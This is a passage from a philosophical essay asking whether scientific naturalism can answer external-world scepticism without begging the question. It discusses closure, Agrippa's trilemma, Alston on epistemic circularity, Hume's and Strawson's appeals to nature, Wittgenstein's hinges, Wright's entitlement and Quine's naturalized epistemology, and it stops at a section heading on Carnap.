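# Naturalism and scepticism: can science answer the sceptic without begging the question?

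## What the sceptic asks and what the naturalist offers

External-world scepticism is the view that we have no knowledge, or no justified belief, about anything outside our own minds. René Descartes gave its classic modern statement in the first of his *Meditations* (1641), where he supposed that he might be dreaming, or that a powerful demon might be deceiving him, and looked for a way to rule this out. Philosophers still study the view mostly because the arguments for it start from premises that seem plausible, and it is hard to say which one to give up.

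Scientific naturalism is the view that the sciences are our best or only guide to what exists and how we know it, and that philosophy has no higher standpoint. Naturalists treat human knowledge as something for science to study. On their account, light strikes the retina, nerves carry signals to the brain, and the brain forms a belief that there is a tree ahead, which is usually right. Critics answer that retinas, nerves and trees are among the things the sceptic put in doubt. They accuse the naturalist of begging the question, which means relying on a premise that the opponent doubts and has no independent reason to accept. The dispute goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Whether the charge is correct depends on what the sceptic has argued and what the naturalist is trying to do in reply, and both sides often leave these vague.

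### The standard argument

Most recent discussions use a short argument built around a sceptical hypothesis: a story, such as a lifelong dream, in which experience is just as it is now but our beliefs about the world are false or true only by accident. Jiménez-Rolland (2024), in *Naturalizing skepticism*, gives it roughly this form, where p is any ordinary claim about the world, such as "there is a hand in front of me":

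1. Knowing that p requires excluding the sceptical hypothesis.
2. We cannot exclude the sceptical hypothesis.
3. Therefore, we do not know that p.

The conclusion extends from one hand to the whole external world only if p is a case in which we are as well placed to know as we ever are. If nobody can know about a hand held up in good light, nobody can know about distant galaxies either.

Premise 1 draws support from a principle called closure: if someone is justified in believing p, and p plainly entails q, then that person is justified in believing q. Someone with good reason to think Anne has two brothers has good reason to think she has at least one. Likewise, "here is a hand" entails "I am not a handless victim of a demon", so anyone justified in believing the first should be justified in believing the second. Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's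 *Skepticism* (revised in 2026) that a demon might give a disembodied mind the experience of hands while dangling some real, unattached hands in front of it. The victim's belief that "here is a hand" would then be true but not knowledge. Closure does not cover that case, because the demon hypothesis no longer entails that the belief is false. The wording of premise 1 does cover it, so the premise needs some support beyond closure.

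Fred Dretske denied closure in 1970 with an example about a zoo. A father sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son that they are zebras. He seems to know this, but his evidence is the stripes and the sign, and mules cleverly disguised by the zoo would come with both. Dretske concluded that the father knows the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules. Defenders of closure reply that the principle does not require the *same* evidence to support both beliefs. The father might have other grounds for dismissing the mules, or he might have needed such grounds before he could trust the stripes, which would help the sceptic.

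Premise 2 is appealing because any test for being awake, such as a pinch or a telephone call to a friend, is one you could dream of passing. But the sceptic cannot defend it by arguing that you do not know you are awake because you would believe you were awake even if you were dreaming. That argument relies on a condition in Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge, that someone who knows a thing would not have believed it had it been false. This condition conflicts with premise 1. Suppose a woman is looking at a chair. Had there been no chair, she would have seen bare floor and not believed in a chair, so she can know that the chair is there. Had a demon been deceiving her, she would still have believed that no demon was, so she cannot know that no demon is deceiving her. On Nozick's condition, then, she can know about the chair without being able to exclude the demon, which premise 1 rules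 out. The condition is probably too strong in any case. In Jonathan Vogel's counterexample, someone forgets a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun. Half an hour later she surely knows that it is no longer cold, although she would believe the same if by some freak it were still cold.

A safer support for premise 2 is that the waking person and her dreaming counterpart have the same experiences and hence the same evidence. Since the dreamer does not know that she is awake, the argument goes, neither does the waking person. Timothy Williamson rejects the step from same experiences to same evidence. On his account our evidence is what we know, and the waking person knows more, for instance that she has hands. Others accept that the evidence is the same but say that the dreamer fails to know only because her belief is false. Comesaña and Klein ask what, on this reply, the evidence against the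 dream is supposed to be. Williamson's account avoids that question, but it shows only that *if* we know ordinary things, then we have evidence against the dream. Someone who wonders whether she knows ordinary things will want a reason to think that she does. Several naturalist replies are conditional in the same way.

### Doubting knowledge and doubting justification

Many people, when they first meet the argument, readily concede that perhaps nobody *knows* that life is not a dream, but say it is still perfectly reasonable to believe that it is not. This is a fair response to a sceptic who sets a very high standard for knowledge. It does not answer the stronger doubt, which is that the belief that one has hands is no better supported than the belief that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

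The stronger doubt does not depend on an unreasonably high standard of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that closure can be stated in degrees: if p entails q, and a person is justified in believing p to degree u, then she is justified in believing q to some degree v, where u ≤ v. This applies however low u is, even if p is merely plausible. So if she has no reason at all to reject the dream hypothesis, she has no reason at all to believe that she has a hand. Burns (2020), in *Agrippa's trilemma*, defends a sceptic of this kind, who asks only for some reason, however weak, that might sway a person who did not already believe the claim.

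Comesaña and Klein think that doubt about knowledge tends to turn into doubt about justification, because someone who knows that she does not know p should suspend judgment about p. That is plausible but open to dispute, since a forecaster may admit that she does not know whether it will rain tomorrow and still reasonably believe that it will. The two doubts are better kept apart, because a naturalist can easily answer the weaker one, about knowledge, and suppose the work finished. Saying that science is fallible but good enough answers someone who demanded certainty, but it begs the question against someone who doubts that observation supports any belief about the world.

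### The older problem

Long before Descartes, the Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity had an argument that needs neither dreams nor demons. Sextus Empiricus recorded it, and philosophers now call it Agrippa's trilemma. Take any belief and ask for a reason, then a reason for that reason, and so on. Three things can happen:

- the reasons go on for ever, each new one as much in need of support as the last;
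- they come back round to a belief already used;
- they stop at a belief for which the speaker has no reason, and which is therefore an assumption.

If regress, circular reasoning and assumption all fail to justify beliefs, no belief is justified. The argument applies to beliefs about one's own mind and to philosophical theories as well as to beliefs about the external world.

Much of the modern theory of knowledge consists of attempts to defend one of these outcomes. Foundationalists say that a chain can stop at a belief justified by something other than a belief, most often by experience. Coherentists let beliefs support one another within a system, and infinitists accept the endless chain. Crispin Wright has proposed that we are entitled to accept certain things without evidence, such as that we are not in a sceptical scenario, because we could justify nothing if we didn't accept them.

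The trilemma poses an obvious problem for naturalists. If asked why we should trust our eyes, a naturalist will cite the science of vision. If asked why we should trust that science, she will cite experiments, but people had to use their eyes to read the results. The ancient sceptics knew a version of this problem, called the problem of the criterion. We must already know which beliefs are true to tell which sources of belief are reliable, but we need a reliable source to tell which beliefs are true.

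### What naturalists offer

Naturalized epistemology studies knowledge as part of empirical science or in continuity with it. Jiménez-Rolland distinguishes three senses of "continuity". A philosopher may admit only the kinds of entity that good scientific theories recognise or at least allow. She may build her theories as scientists do, with a few principles linked to the rest of science. Or she may treat her claims as answerable to empirical evidence. Each comes in degrees, so the range of positions is wide.

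The most radical naturalists would replace the traditional theory of knowledge with science. W. V. Quine proposed treating it as a chapter of psychology, the study of how human beings get from stimulation of the senses to theories about the world. The most moderate keep the subject's old questions and use science only to inform the answers. Chase Wrenn, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Epistemology*, gives Alvin Goldman as the example. For Goldman, philosophical reflection works out what knowledge and justification are, and psychology then finds out which of our ways of forming beliefs meet the description. Others look to different sciences. Thomas Kuhn's successors used history and sociology because they held that scientists do not choose between theories on the data alone. Liberal naturalists deny that anything supernatural exists but hold that reasons, persons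 and values are part of nature without being objects of natural science. They need a different answer to the sceptic, since they do not expect science to supply all of it.

Most scientific naturalists share a conditional commitment. As Jiménez-Rolland puts it, if there is any interesting knowledge at all, then we can use means continuous with science to find out whether we have it. This does not guarantee that we will find any. He borrows Hans Reichenbach's image of a fisher who casts a net into an unknown part of the ocean. The fisher does not know whether there are fish there, but knows that catching any will take a net.

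PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports how many philosophers hold such views. The figures come from a 2020 survey of 1,785 respondents, who could say that they accept a view or lean towards it.

| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphilosophy | naturalism | 50.2% |
| | non-naturalism | 31.1% |
| External world | non-sceptical realism | 79.5% |
| | idealism | 6.6% |
| | scepticism | 5.4% |
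| Epistemic justification | externalism | 50.5% |
| | internalism | 35.7% |

The questions gave only labels, and "naturalism" can mean anything from Quine's view to a mild respect for science, so the 50% figure does not measure how many people would replace the theory of knowledge with psychology. Respondents seem to have found the word unclear, since 236 of them skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough, compared with 21 for the question about the external world. The low figure for scepticism is easier to interpret, because even if every sceptic in the sample were also a naturalist, the great majority of naturalists would still reject scepticism. A successful argument that naturalism leads to scepticism would therefore be a problem for nearly all of them.

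### Two ways of arguing in a circle

Suppose Ruth wonders whether her eyesight is reliable. She might argue, "My eyesight is reliable; therefore my eyesight is reliable." The argument is valid, as any argument from p to p is, but it can't establish anything because its conclusion is the same as its premise. William Alston called this logical circularity.

Now suppose she reads an eye chart instead. She calls out the top letter as an E, walks up to the chart, and sees that it is an E. She does the same for the next thirty letters, gets twenty-nine right, and concludes that her eyesight is reliable. That conclusion is not among her premises, which are individual results such as "I took this letter to be an E, and it is an E." But she relied on her eyes to establish what each letter was. If someone kept challenging her premises, she would eventually have to say that her eyes can be trusted.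 *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) gave its name to this pattern, in which one relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable.

Ruth can check her eyesight by asking an optician what the letters are, but she has to hear the answer, so this does not help if she doubts her senses in general. Cameras and instruments do not help either, since somebody must look at the photograph or read the dial. Trusting the senses leads to successful predictions, but we find out that a prediction succeeded by observing. Alston calls a source "basic" when every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source, and he finds it plausible that sense perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. He does not claim to have proved this, and he has not ruled out that a purely a priori argument of the kind Descartes attempted might succeed.

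Ruth's chart test, as described, is worth something because she could fail it. If her distance vision were blurred, the letter she called out from across the room would often differ from the one she saw close up. Wrenn reports that naturalists make the same defence of science, which could have turned out to be unjustified by its own standards. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, compared such procedures to asking a man whether he is honest, when he will say yes either way. That comparison is too harsh for Ruth's test, but the test would be worthless if she stayed where she was and checked each letter by looking again in the same way.

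But even the better test detects only certain faults. Goldman suggests that unreliable vision would probably err at random, producing many conflicting beliefs that we would notice. Markus Lammenranta, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, replies that the errors may be systematic. If Ruth's eyes turned every E into an F at any distance, she would score perfectly. A lifelong dream is a systematic error of this sort, which its inventors designed to pass every check. So a self-check that could have failed is evidence against some kinds of error, but not against the one the sceptic describes.

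### Must Ruth be able to tell?

Ruth read street signs for years before she thought of the chart. Suppose her eyes were excellent. Was she justified in believing what she read? Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer through reflection, and externalists deny this. An externalist can say that Ruth was justified all along because her eyes were reliable, whether or not she could have shown that they were. Reliabilism, the most popular externalist view, holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Internalists find this unsatisfying because Ruth would have had exactly the same things to reflect on if she had been dreaming.

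Naturalists can be externalists or internalists. Wrenn lists Goldman among the externalists and Donald Davidson and John Pollock among the internalists, though he thinks that many naturalists, perhaps most, are reliabilists. The choice affects how serious epistemic circularity looks. If Ruth must be justified in trusting her eyes before they can justify anything, the chart test can never begin. If she needs only good eyes and no reason to distrust them, her premises are justified, and perhaps her conclusion is too.

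### What would count as an answer

"Answering the sceptic" can mean four different achievements, and philosophers who disagree about whether science achieves it are sometimes thinking of different ones.

Persuading the sceptic is the hardest task. Lammenranta distinguishes showing something, which takes a good argument with justified premises, from showing it *to* somebody, which takes premises that the audience accepts. An eye chart, for example, won't persuade someone who distrusts all eyesight. Hilary Kornblith, whom Jiménez-Rolland quotes, concludes that rational persuasion is impossible because the sceptic has no beliefs and accepts no inferences, so the argument would have to have no premises and no steps. This is true of a thoroughgoing Pyrrhonian, but the external-world sceptic usually grants that we know our own experiences and can reason from them. Kornblith's point therefore doesn't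 rule out every argument against her, though she can still reject arguments from optics without weakening her position.

Refuting the sceptical argument requires less than persuading a sceptic. The premises trouble us because we find them plausible ourselves, so we need only a good reason to reject one of them. A reliabilist may reject premise 1 by saying that knowledge requires only that we are not in fact dreaming and that our faculties in fact work well. This reply relies on a theory of what knowledge is and need not use any scientific findings, so it avoids the charge of circularity. The charge applies again when someone asks whether our faculties do in fact work well, because that is an empirical question.

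A person may also want to answer the sceptic to satisfy herself. Alston describes someone who relies on her senses in practice but is perplexed because she can see no adequate reason for doing so. He thinks Descartes was in this situation. An epistemically circular argument cannot persuade someone who does not trust the senses even in practice. But Alston argues that it can give the perplexed person reasons for relying on her senses, as she already does, provided that sense experience can justify beliefs without prior proof that it is reliable. Stricter internalists will not accept this condition.

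The remaining achievement is to explain how knowledge is possible. James Higginbotham argued in 1992 that naturalized epistemology does this by explaining how knowledge actually comes about. A theory of how pigeons find their way home assumes that they do find it, and nobody objects to that assumption. The physiology of vision is the right sort of answer for someone who wonders how creatures with eyes like ours could learn anything about distant objects. Traditional epistemologists want an explanation that doesn't assume any of the knowledge it explains, and they do not think physiology can provide one.

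## Hume to Strawson: the reply that nobody can hold the doubt

Descartes thought he could answer his own doubts. In the later *Meditations* he argued that he had an idea of a perfect being, that only a perfect being could have caused it, and that such a being would not deceive him. He also held that God had given him a strong inclination to believe that his sensations come from bodies, and no faculty for finding out otherwise. He concluded that bodies exist, since God would otherwise be a deceiver.

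Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who commented on the manuscript, noticed the problem now called the Cartesian circle. Descartes relied on clear and distinct perception at each step of his proof that God exists, but he relied on God's existence to show that such perceptions are true. Descartes replied that he could not doubt such a perception while he attended to it, and that he needed God only to guarantee what he remembered having perceived clearly. Scholars still argue over whether this reply avoids the circle. The reply relies on what he is unable to doubt, and a demon who can make him believe falsehoods can presumably also make him unable to doubt them.

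Thomas Reid's 1785 remark about asking a man whether he is honest was aimed at any attempt to prove by reasoning that reasoning is trustworthy. The remark was unfair to Ruth's eye chart, but it is fair to Descartes, who had doubted all his faculties together and had nothing left to check them with. If his faculties were unreliable, they could mislead him in the proof of God as easily as anywhere else. Reid opposed Hume, but *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on Hume's arguments, notes that Reid came to agree with Hume that reason cannot defend reason.

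In *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, Millican (2025) gives considerable weight to a paragraph of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) in which Hume argues against Descartes. Hume wrote that no first principle has a privilege over the others, and that even if one did, we could not take a step beyond it without using the faculties we had resolved not to trust. Such doubt would be incurable, he said, but no human being can reach it, and some of his readers have built a whole reply to the sceptic on that last remark.

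### Two doubts from a science of human nature

In *Scepticism, Naturalism And Transcendental Arguments*, the first chapter of his 1985 book, P. F. Strawson describes Hume as both arch-sceptic and arch-naturalist. The two roles are connected because Hume arrived at scepticism through psychology. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he tried to study the mind by observation, partly to explain why people believe what they do. He looked for the causes of our most general beliefs and concluded that good reasoning was not one of those causes.

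One of these beliefs is that the future will resemble the past. Echeverri (2025), in *Humean Skepticism and Entitlement*, reconstructs the sceptical argument that later philosophers drew from Hume. Applied to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, it goes roughly like this:

1. Past sunrises do not by themselves favour this belief over rivals that fit the same observations, such as that a meteorite will put an end to sunrises tonight.
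2. If a person's evidence does not favour a belief over its rivals, the belief is rational only if she has independent support for it.
3. Nobody has independent support for this belief.
4. Therefore the belief is not rational.

We follow premise 2 in ordinary life, though it may look demanding. Echeverri imagines an archaeologist who looks at the shadow of an ancient monolith and concludes that it is two o'clock. Besides seeing the shadow, she needs to know how the monolith works as a clock and how its builders divided the day. In the case of the sunrise, we need to know that nature is uniform. We cannot establish this by pure reasoning, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature will change its course. We cannot establish it from experience either, because "nature has been uniform so far, so it will go on being uniform" is another prediction from past cases. Relying on induction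 here is epistemically circular, as relying on eyesight was in the earlier case.

Hume concluded that custom, or habit, produces such beliefs. He pointed out that someone who studies a single circle can draw the same conclusions as someone who has surveyed every circle. But nobody who had seen only one body move after a blow could infer that the next one would. We come to expect the movement through repetition, although the hundredth case contains nothing to reason from that the first lacked.

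Hume's step from "unjustified" to "caused by habit" is less secure than he made it look. Jones (2000), in *Can We Infer Naturalism from Scepticism?*, describes a Mr Violet who believes that a band is coming to town because he has seen hoax posters. His belief is badly supported, but he still holds it for a reason. Someone might likewise expect the sunrise because she believes that nature is uniform, which would be a bad reason but not merely a habit. When Mr Violet learns of the hoax, he phones the venue. People who accept Hume's argument, however, still set their alarm clocks as usual, which suggests that evidence never sustained their belief. Jones allows the inference to a non-rational cause in cases like theirs, but concludes that the general argument he builds on it fails.

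Hume judged the belief in bodies more harshly. He took it as obvious that only perceptions are ever present to the mind. The table we see seems to shrink as we walk away, while the real table stays the same size, so what we saw was only an image. Yet everyone, including philosophers most of the time, takes these perceptions to be lasting objects. Hume's explanation was that when someone looks at a table, shuts her eyes and looks again, her two perceptions are so alike that her mind treats them as one thing. Her imagination then fills the gap by supposing that the thing was there all along. Hume thought this belief was false, because a perception ends when the perceiving does. Philosophers have replaced it with the more careful belief that bodies cause our perceptions and resemble them. But we learn that one thing causes another by observing the two together, and nobody has ever observed a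 body alongside the perception it is supposed to cause.

This doubt depends on a theory of perception. Fogelman (2022), in *Beyond Doubt, Beyond Justification*, points out that a philosopher could remove it by showing that we perceive tables directly, but would still have to answer Descartes's dream argument. Fogelman also thinks that the mere lack of a justification did not much trouble Hume, who wanted to show that people are less rational than philosophers had supposed. Hume was troubled because he had traced the belief to a process that makes mistakes. In modern terms, he had found a defeater, a consideration that removes any justification a belief would otherwise have. If that is the problem, learning that the process is irresistible hardly helps.

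### Nature comes to the rescue

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that his sceptical reflections left him in despair, and that nature cured him. He dined, played backgammon and talked with his friends, and when he returned to his speculations a few hours later, he could not take them seriously. Smith, in *Hume and Liberal Naturalism*, reads the passage as a kind of therapy, in which returning to ordinary life gives detached reflection its proper place among other human activities.

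Norman Kemp Smith made more of it in two papers of 1905. He thought the key to Hume was the subordination of reason to feeling and instinct. Beliefs in external bodies and in causes are "natural beliefs" which we can neither avoid nor do without, so sceptical arguments cannot dislodge them. Fogelman notices that Kemp Smith's Hume justifies these beliefs by their origin in Nature, whose promptings are wholesome and beneficial, rather than by their inevitability. Nature then guarantees our beliefs as God did for Descartes, and a sceptic can ask how we know that its promptings are beneficial. If the answer is that we have observed how well our instincts serve us, then we have relied on our senses and on induction to show that we can trust them.

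Strawson's version avoids this difficulty because it does not try to justify anything. He first reviews other people's answers, including G. E. Moore's claim to have proved that external things exist by holding up his hands, and Rudolf Carnap's claim that the sceptic's question is meaningless because no experience could settle it. Strawson largely agrees with Barry Stroud, a contemporary critic of such answers, that Moore was dogmatic and that the question does seem meaningful. He then proposes that we set the sceptic's challenge aside without trying to answer it. Arguments for and against the existence of bodies are idle, he says, because neither kind influences what we believe. He calls this position naturalism and distinguishes it from W. V. Quine's naturalism, which hands the study of knowledge over to science.

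As it stands, that is a remark about psychology, but Fogelman finds an argument behind it. When we ask a person for a reason to believe something, we want a reason on which she could base her belief. Nobody could base the belief in bodies on a reason, since people hold it before they start to reason and would keep it if every proof collapsed. Fogelman compares it with breathing: a woman may learn why breathing is good for her, but she does not then begin to breathe for that reason. It is therefore pointless to ask for reasons to believe in bodies or to give them. Strawson still gives reason a large role within the framework that nature imposes. We can check particular beliefs against each other, refine our methods of prediction, and reject much of what we are inclined to believe.

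Strawson had used similar arguments before, but with more support. In 1952 he said that asking whether induction in general is reasonable is like asking whether the law is legal, since proportioning belief to evidence is part of what we mean by "reasonable". In 1962 he defended our practice of praising and blaming one another by showing that the excuses we accept have nothing to do with whether determinism is true. He added only as a further point that we could not give up this practice anyway. Fogelman observes that when Strawson discusses belief in bodies, he offers no separate diagnosis of what is wrong with the sceptic's demand. His reply there depends entirely on the fact that we cannot stop believing.

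### Whether a belief is better for being unavoidable

Weintraub (2003), in *The Naturalistic Response to Scepticism*, distinguishes two ways of turning our inability to hold sceptical doubt into a reply to the sceptic. On the first, a belief is justified because we are psychologically determined to hold it. On the second, natural beliefs set the limits within which reason may operate, and the sceptic oversteps them by arguing for his position. She rejects both as implausible and denies that either is predominantly Hume's.

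Being unable to give up a belief does not justify it. Fogelman gives the example of a person with paranoia who cannot help believing, wrongly, that other people are watching him and plotting against him. His inability to think otherwise is no evidence that he is right. Nor does it help that the whole human race shares the belief in bodies, since a defect could be universal too, and Hume believed that he had found one. Fogelman suggests that an argument from compulsion could show at most that whatever makes a belief inescapable also makes it true. The justification would then come from that further fact, which we would need some reason to accept.

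Kevin Meeker, in a book on Hume reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, separates the claim that our beliefs have no merit as regards truth or evidence from the recommendation that we give them up. If we cannot give them up, it is pointless to recommend it and unfair to blame anyone for continuing to believe, but this does not affect the claim that the beliefs lack merit. As Echeverri remarks of similar proposals, a person who is excused for a belief, or whose belief is exempt from assessment, still does not have a rational belief. A sceptic who never expected anyone to stop believing in tables can therefore agree with everything Strawson says about human psychology.

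The proposal about limits is harder to assess because it depends on where the limits come from. If they are simply the beliefs we cannot shake off, the proposal repeats the appeal to compulsion. They might instead be conditions for thinking at all. Strawson seems to favour this view in *Foreword to P.f. Strawson's scepticism and naturalism*, where he calls the beliefs in question the presuppositions of all human thought and enquiry. The sceptic's doubt would then undermine the thinking it depends on. But Strawson had accepted Stroud's objection that such arguments show at most that we must *believe* in bodies in order to think, and a belief could be necessary for thought and still be false. When Hilary Putnam later commented on the book, Strawson said it was perhaps too strong to claim that the sceptic leaves himself no resources for coherent thought.

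The sceptic does not obviously break any rule, either. In the argument about the sunrise, he takes a standard that archaeologists use and applies it to one more case. Perhaps the standard does not extend that far, but someone has to show why, and the fact that we would carry on believing anyway does not show it.

### Hume's own replies

Millican argues that Hume did not hold that nature defeats scepticism. He examines the four topics on which commentators have most often attributed this view to Hume.

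There is no sceptical problem about causation for an appeal to nature to solve. Hume set out to clarify the idea of a cause, identified the impression he thought it came from, offered two definitions, and gave rules for judging causes and effects. When critics accused him of doubting that whatever begins to exist has a cause, he denied it.

Hume also gives a constructive account of moral responsibility. He thought a person is answerable for an action when it comes from her intentions or from something lasting in her character, and that feelings of approval or disapproval then settle whether we praise or blame her. In one passage he does say that no philosophical theory can alter these feelings. A man who has been robbed is no less annoyed when someone tells him that everything is for the best in the universe as a whole. Millican grants that this is close to Strawson, but Hume adds it as an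 afterthought, against a theological view he did not accept.

Induction raises a sceptical problem, though Hume calls it one only in the *Enquiry*. He replies there that extreme scepticism could do no lasting good, and that human life would perish if everyone lived by it. His famous line that nature is always too strong for principle only explains why we need not fear that outcome. Millican argues that Hume's reply would still work even if we *could* live as sceptics, whereas Strawson's would not.

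The prediction that human life would perish is itself an induction, so Hume cannot use it to prove that induction is reliable. Millican does not think Hume was trying to. A sceptic who accepts the prediction has a good reason not to follow his own advice, and one who refuses to predict anything cannot promise us any benefit from following it. On Millican's reading, this argument rests on a policy that Hume sketches just after his criticism of Descartes, which is to begin by trusting our faculties and withdraw that trust if experience shows that they fail. Our inability to prove induction's basic assumption does not show that induction fails, and we have discovered no such failure.

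Hume did think he had discovered a failure in the case of bodies. Near the end of his discussion in the *Treatise*, he says that he is inclined to place no faith in his senses, and the only remedy he offers is "carelessness and in-attention". Millican finds it implausible that anyone could rest content with a belief he knows to be confused. Not thinking about the problem also hardly vindicates the belief. Hume is milder in the *Enquiry*, where he leaves room for a belief in some unknown cause of our perceptions, an idea so minimal that he expects no sceptic to bother attacking it. Millican concedes that this, together with the policy of default trust, may be the nearest the older Hume came to Strawson's position on bodies.

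Other scholars reject the naturalist reading from the opposite side. According to the London Review of Books' *Hume and Scepticism*, Robert Fogelin mainly objects that it seriously undervalues Hume's scepticism. Meeker goes further and reads Hume as holding that no belief is better justified than its contrary. Meeker's reviewer doubts this, because Hume says he set out the arguments against reason only to confirm his own theory of belief, and then carried on with his science in good spirits. Millican's reading explains that confidence better than Meeker's. The dispute about Hume does not decide whether Strawson was right, but Strawson loses some support if the argument is his own invention rather than Hume's.

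Hume also offers an alternative that looks better than Strawson's, which is to trust our faculties by default. Default trust gives us a reason to treat the paranoid man's belief differently from the expectation of sunrise, since ordinary evidence counts against only the paranoid belief. It also leaves our faculties open to criticism. A determined sceptic will ask what entitles us to this default. Hume's criticism of Descartes partly answers him. If we must not trust our faculties until we have shown that they deserve it, we can never show it, and the sceptic has no more right than anyone else to the reasoning he uses. This makes the sceptic's demand look unreasonable, although it does not show that our faculties are reliable.

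### Commitments exempt from doubt

Strawson's best ally is Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *On Certainty*, published after his death from his last notebooks, Wittgenstein compared certain propositions to the hinges of a door. A historian who wants to know when a battle took place does not first establish that the earth existed before she was born. She could not ask her question unless she took some such things for granted, just as a door cannot turn unless its hinges stay put.

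Strawson calls such beliefs groundless, following Hume and Wittgenstein, but Fogelman shows that these two meant different things by it. Hume meant beliefs that we have tried and failed to justify, whereas Wittgenstein meant propositions at least as certain as anything we could offer in their support. Strawson's own examples, from 1992, were that his elder daughter's name was Julia and that the French for "rabbit" is "lapin". He could have found evidence for these if challenged, but he knew them too well to believe them *because* of the evidence. On Fogelman's reading, Wittgenstein also held that a reasonable doubt needs a positive reason, and that doubt makes no sense where no such reason is conceivable.

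This improves on the appeal to compulsion because it excludes a man's belief that strangers are plotting against him. There are plenty of reasons to doubt that belief, whether or not he can respond to them. The idea is harder to extend to bodies. All the evidence supports the belief that Julia's name is Julia, including birth certificates and thirty years of calling her by it, but it is evidence only for someone who already trusts their senses. If the sceptic is right that our experience would be the same without bodies, the belief in them has no comparable support of its own. The sceptic also needs no positive reason to think that we are dreaming, since he claims only that our evidence does not favour waking life over the dream. Wittgenstein himself called "there are physical objects" nonsense and, as Fogelman reads him, never counted it among the propositions beyond doubt. He was arguing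 with idealists, who hold that tables depend on minds, not with sceptics.

Crispin Wright has tried to supply what is missing. In *Warrant for Nothing*, Wright (2004) calls a proposition a "cornerstone" of a region of thought if, roughly, we could not rationally claim a warrant for any belief in that region without a warrant for the proposition itself. One example is the proposition that my senses are working properly now. Wright thinks we are entitled to accept cornerstones without evidence and without having done anything to earn the warrant. *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright 2014) develops the idea and opens with the hinges. In terms of the sunrise argument, he accepts that past observations are not enough and that we need independent support, but denies that the support has to be evidence.

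On Echeverri's account, Wright holds that we have such a warrant because trusting cornerstones helps us towards our goals as enquirers, and we could not find anything out without that trust. Echeverri doubts that this makes the trust rational in the sense the sceptic had in mind. A traveller with only one map has good reason to use it, but that reason doesn't make the map more likely to be accurate. Fogelman raises the same objection to purely practical defences of natural belief, which show only that we do well to hold the belief when we wanted to know whether it is true.

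Strawson's point about nature has a more modest use in dealing with a second problem for hinges. A community might bring up its children to treat an oracle's word as beyond question. They would have a hinge of a sort, but we presumably do not want to say that they are entitled to it. Belief in bodies is different because people hold it whatever their upbringing, and nobody has an alternative to compare it with. So unavoidability could help to identify which commitments are candidates for trust without evidence, even though it cannot supply the entitlement.

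### Whether the reply begs the question

Strawson does not argue "we cannot help believing in bodies, therefore there are bodies". That argument would be bad, and it would beg the question if its premise were a finding about human brains, since brains are bodies. He could put the premise in a form that the sceptic can accept, because anyone can test it by trying to stop believing in the chair she is sitting on. But Hume's explanation of why we cannot stop rests on observations of how people form habits. Echeverri reports the complaint, already known to Kemp Smith, that Hume can hardly generalise from such observations while holding that induction gives us no reason to believe anything.

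Strawson's version of the reply avoids circularity by changing the question. The sceptic asked whether our beliefs about the world have any justification, and Strawson replies that asking is pointless. Fogelman's answer to him is persuasive. A person can be unable to give up a belief and still want to know whether it is right, even if she doesn't expect the answer to change what she believes. She has a serious reason for wanting to know if all her other knowledge of the world depends on that belief. Strawson's reply will satisfy someone who was afraid that philosophical arguments might make her abandon ordinary life, but it won't help someone who finds the sceptical argument convincing and wants to know which premise to reject.

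## 1969 to 1975: Quine makes the theory of knowledge part of science

Strawson set the sceptic's challenge aside, but W. V. Quine, an American logician, kept the question of how people get from experience to beliefs about the world and argued that scientists should answer it. His best-known argument for this, in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), starts from the failure of an older project.

### The project Quine gave up

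Quine compared the theory of knowledge with work on the foundations of mathematics. Around 1900, logicians had a "conceptual" aim, to define mathematical terms in clearer ones, and a "doctrinal" aim, to prove mathematical laws from more obvious ones. Success in the first would have helped with the second. If someone could define every mathematical term in the vocabulary of logic, every mathematical truth would become a truth of logic, and Quine thought such truths are either obvious or follow by obvious steps from obvious truths. But the definitions turned out to need set theory as well as logic, and the axioms of set theory are less obvious than most of the theorems mathematicians want to derive from them. Kurt Gödel also proved that no consistent system of axioms can cover all of mathematics.

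Empiricists had the same two aims for knowledge of nature. They wanted to explain what a body is in terms of sense experience, and to justify beliefs about bodies by deriving them from sense experience. On Quine's reading, Hume achieved the first aim by identifying an apple with the impressions people have of it. Some statements about an apple in plain view then became statements about present impressions, which a person can know directly. But "apples fall when dropped" and "this apple will fall" still went beyond anyone's impressions so far. Quine saw no progress on the second aim since Hume, and wrote that "the Humean predicament is the human predicament."

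Two devices had brought progress on the conceptual side. One was contextual definition, which Quine credited to Jeremy Bentham. It explains a word by translating whole sentences that contain it. "The average family has 1.8 children" means that the number of children divided by the number of families is 1.8, so no object has to be identified as the average family. A philosopher could likewise hope to translate sentences about apples into sentences about impressions without saying which impressions an apple is. The other device was set theory. Starting from impressions, a philosopher could form sets of them, then sets of those sets, until he reached something with the formal properties of a body. Quine warned that a philosopher who had meant to believe only in impressions would then have to believe in all the abstract objects of mathematics.

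Bertrand Russell wanted such a translation in order to explain how physics can be verified. Hume had pointed out that nobody observes a body alongside the perception it is supposed to cause. In an essay on sense-data and physics, Russell applied this point to physicists, who test their theories by correlating physical objects with what people see and feel. If they can observe only one side of the correlation, they can never verify it. Physicists could rely on some principle, known without evidence, that lets them infer the causes of sensations, but physics would then no longer rest wholly on observation. Russell preferred a second solution, in which philosophers define physical objects as functions of sense-data, so that the correlation has no unobserved side.

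### How far Carnap got

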